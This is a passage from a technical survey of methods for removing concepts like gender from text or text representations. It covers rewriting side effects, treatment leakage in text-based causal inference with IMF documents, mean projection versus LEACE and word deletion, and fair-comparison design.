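These side effects matter when a researcher uses rewriting to measure a concept's influence. Suppose that changing a biography's subject from a woman to a man raises a hiring model's score by 0.04, but rewriting any text also makes its prose smoother, which raises the score by another 0.10. If the original scores 0.50, the rewrite scores 0.64, and the difference of 0.14 is 3.5 times the actual effect of gender.

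In 2024, David Reber and colleagues proposed RATE, a method for studying models that score text. It rewrites the text a second time to restore the original value. In the example, the second rewrite describes a woman again but keeps the smoother prose, so it scores 0.60. The difference between the two rewrites' scores, 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04, is the true effect. The unedited reconstructions of biographies in the decoding experiments serve a similar purpose.

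The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both rewrites. If the second pass smoothed the prose further and added another 0.02, the estimate would fall to 0.02. The method also can't correct for a change that always accompanies the concept, such as adding "dedicated" whenever the model describes a woman.

### Measuring what a rewrite preserves

Deleting a whole text hides the concept but leaves nothing useful, so an evaluation also has to measure what a rewrite preserves. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful set of measures, although its goal is to hide who wrote a student's forum post rather than a concept such as gender. The method separates a post into its content and structure, adds examples by students with a similar style, and has a language model write five versions. It then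 chooses the version whose style is closest to a noisy average of the five.

They measured usefulness in four ways:

- They compared the meaning of the original and the rewrite with a sentence encoder.
- They compared the style with two other encoders, one of which had played no part in making the rewrites.
- They trained classifiers on rewritten posts and tested them on original ones.
- They asked 24 students which of two rewrites sounded more like the original author.

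Models trained on the rewrites scored at most 1.8 points lower than models trained on the originals. But the choice of task affected how much damage the test could reveal. When the task was to predict a post's academic subject, six of the seven rewriting methods scored within 0.3 points of the originals. When it was to predict how confused the student sounded, the losses ranged from 0.3 to 10.1 points, because confusion shows in the tone. An evaluation of gender removal should likewise include one task that depends on tone and one that depends on facts.

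Li and colleagues also tested their method against three kinds of attacker that tried to guess who wrote a text. The method made guessing harder for all three on every dataset. Several simpler methods hid the author better on the main dataset but changed the style more.

### Treatment leakage

Studies of cause and effect need especially careful removal. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme affects children's health. A government's political will may influence both whether it accepts the programme and how healthy its children are. Political will is therefore a confounder, and a comparison that ignores it is biased. Statistical tables don't record political will, but IMF documents describe it, so the researcher can use them to compare similar countries.

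The documents also describe the programme. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) call this problem treatment leakage in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*. In *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2026) point out that using only documents written before the programme began doesn't solve it. A doctor who writes "I will give" a drug reveals the treatment as clearly as one who writes "I gave" it.

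Leakage distorts the propensity score, the estimated probability that a country receives the programme. A common method weights each country that received the programme by the inverse of this probability, and every other country by the inverse of the probability of not receiving it. A country that received the programme despite a probability of 0.25 counts four times, because it stands in for similar countries that did not. If the text reveals which countries received the programme, the estimated probability is near 1 for those countries and near 0 for the rest. Nearly all the countries then count about once, so the weighting no longer corrects for differences between the two groups.

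The 2022 paper demonstrated the problem on artificial documents, with a true effect of 5:

| Text used for the correction | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | −2.3 |
| Whole documents | −7.0 |
| Documents without the paragraphs about the treatment | 3.5 |
| Documents that had also lost paragraphs about the confounder | −2.9 |

Using the whole documents gave a worse estimate than using no text. Cutting the right paragraphs brought the estimate closer to the true value of 5, which fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.8. Cutting too much brought back the original bias. The researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to cut because they had generated the documents themselves.

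### Four remedies for leakage

The 2026 paper compares four automatic remedies. Two cut passages from the text, and two edit a numerical representation of it:

- The first cuts passages that resemble known descriptions of the treatment.
- The second trains a classifier to recognise passages that strongly predict the treatment, then cuts them.
- The third represents each document by the share of its words that belong to each of several topics, then deletes the topics most closely associated with the treatment.
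- The fourth applies INLP to vectors of weighted word counts.

Each remedy has a setting for how much to remove. Daoud and colleagues tested them on 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 documents. A moderate setting generally gave the least bias. Deleting topics removed almost all of the bias, but its estimates varied much more between datasets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 compared with about 0.5 for the others. The two methods that cut passages removed nearly as much bias, and INLP removed far less.

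The simulation favoured the first three remedies, because each paragraph was about the treatment, the confounder or something unrelated. INLP may also have removed information about the confounder, because that information helps to predict the treatment. If the researchers fitted INLP to the documents they analysed, the problem Johansson warns about with fitted datasets is another possible cause.

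They then applied the remedies to real IMF documents to estimate the effects of programmes with conditions on public-sector employment. Using only country statistics, they estimated that such programmes raised vaccination rates by about 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the vaccine. Adding the documents raised the estimates to between 7 and 10 points. Across 291 versions of the text representation, with different remedies and settings, the vaccination estimates were mostly between 5 and 13 points. The estimated effect on child mortality ranged from about −15 to −5 points, but was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

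The vaccination estimates were stable, which suggests that leakage had little influence on them. But Daoud and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may instead have been stable because the documents mix political will and policy too thoroughly for any of the remedies to separate them.

### Why equal averages defeat the correction

A more basic problem with using mean projection here is that it makes the average vectors of the treated and untreated documents equal. This removes the difference between the groups' averages that makes a confounder useful.

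Suppose a shop wants to know whether positive reviews increase sales. Of 100 positive reviews, 80 are of books and 20 of films. Of 100 negative reviews, 30 are of books and 70 of films. Of the people who read a negative review, 50 percent buy the item if it is a book and 30 percent if it is a film. A positive review raises either rate by 10 percentage points. The average purchase rate is 56 percent for positive reviews and 36 percent for negative ones. The difference is 20 points, twice the true effect, because more of the positive reviews are of books, which sell at a higher rate than films.

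After mean projection removes sentiment from the review vectors, a linear regression that adjusts for them still gives 20 points. The regression corrects for differences between the groups' average vectors, which the projection has removed. Weighting by a logistic propensity model gives the same answer. Because the edited vectors are linearly guarded, the model assigns every review the same probability, so all the reviews in a group have equal weight. If words like "loved" and "hated" are instead deleted from the reviews, "book" and "film" remain, and an analyst who compares reviews of the same kind of product gets the true 10 points.

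Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) found this pattern in *The Confounder Trap* when they compared word deletion with LEACE on the same artificial documents. They ran 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. Here, a propensity is extreme if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Representation used for the correction | Bias with regression | Bias with weighting | Documents with extreme propensities |
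|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | not applicable |
| All topics | 0.019 | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Topics after deleting the treatment words | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | almost none |

LEACE fixed the extreme propensities but left the same bias as no correction. The argument about equal averages also applies to mean projection, so mean projection would leave the same bias with these linear methods. A nonlinear correction might still use patterns that LEACE or mean projection leaves behind.

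The comparison favours word deletion because a known list of words defined the treatment. No such list exists for politeness, and gender in biographies also shows in many words outside any list. If only the treated documents contain listed words, the blanks left by deletion also reveal which documents were treated. In a test with real Amazon reviews and a language model, Neubrander and colleagues therefore hid the listed words only while training the model, then computed the final vectors from the full reviews. With a simulated yes-or-no outcome, this reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak and from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. They did not test LEACE on these reviews.

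### Predicting the effect of a text edit

CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar David Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, can be used to test whether editing a vector predicts how a model would respond to an edit of the text. People edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the service, while leaving the rest alone. The difference between a model's predictions for the original and edited reviews is the effect that an explanation method should predict. The researchers included INLP among the methods they tested, but the benchmark came out before mean projection.

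Editing a text and erasing a concept from its representation can have different effects even if the erasure is perfect, because only the edit changes the concept to a particular value. Suppose a frozen model's score is twice the service coordinate plus the food coordinate, and the service coordinate is 1 for good service and −1 for bad. Editing a review from good to bad service lowers the score by 4. If good and bad service are equally common and unrelated to food, mean projection moves the service coordinate to 0, which lowers the score by only 2. Deleting every mention of service may match erasure more closely, but a biography has no equally natural edit for removing gender.

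Mean projection also differs from rewriting when concepts are correlated. If restaurants with good service also tend to have good food, mean projection changes the representation's information about both, whereas a careful human editor changes only the comments on service.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Results for edited vectors and edited texts usually come from different experiments, so they are not directly comparable. A fair test would apply both edits to the same biographies and keep four things the same.

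The choice of encoder alone changed the accuracy of predicting gender by up to 5.7 points in the tests on scrubbed CVs. An encoder can also add information that the text doesn't contain. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) warns that an encoder trained on later documents can put information about a treatment into the vector of a text written before the treatment.

The attacker for each edit must be the same type of classifier, trained from scratch on the same number of edited examples. A linear attacker alone would favour mean projection, so the test should include nonlinear attackers too.

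GenWriter's classifier was trained on rewritten biographies and tested on originals, while experiments with mean projection normally edit both sets, so the two designs measure different things. The training and test sets should also have the same mix of genders and professions for both methods.

Researchers can encode each rewritten biography and measure how far its vector has moved from the original. But the same distance can reflect different amounts of damage, because mean projection moves a vector along one direction and a rewrite can move it along many. Researchers learn more by adjusting the methods until an attacker predicts gender equally well after each, then comparing how well a new classifier predicts profession.

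Each method also needs its own control. For mean projection, the control is deleting a random direction with similar variance, and for rewriting, it is a paraphrase in which the same language model leaves gender unchanged.
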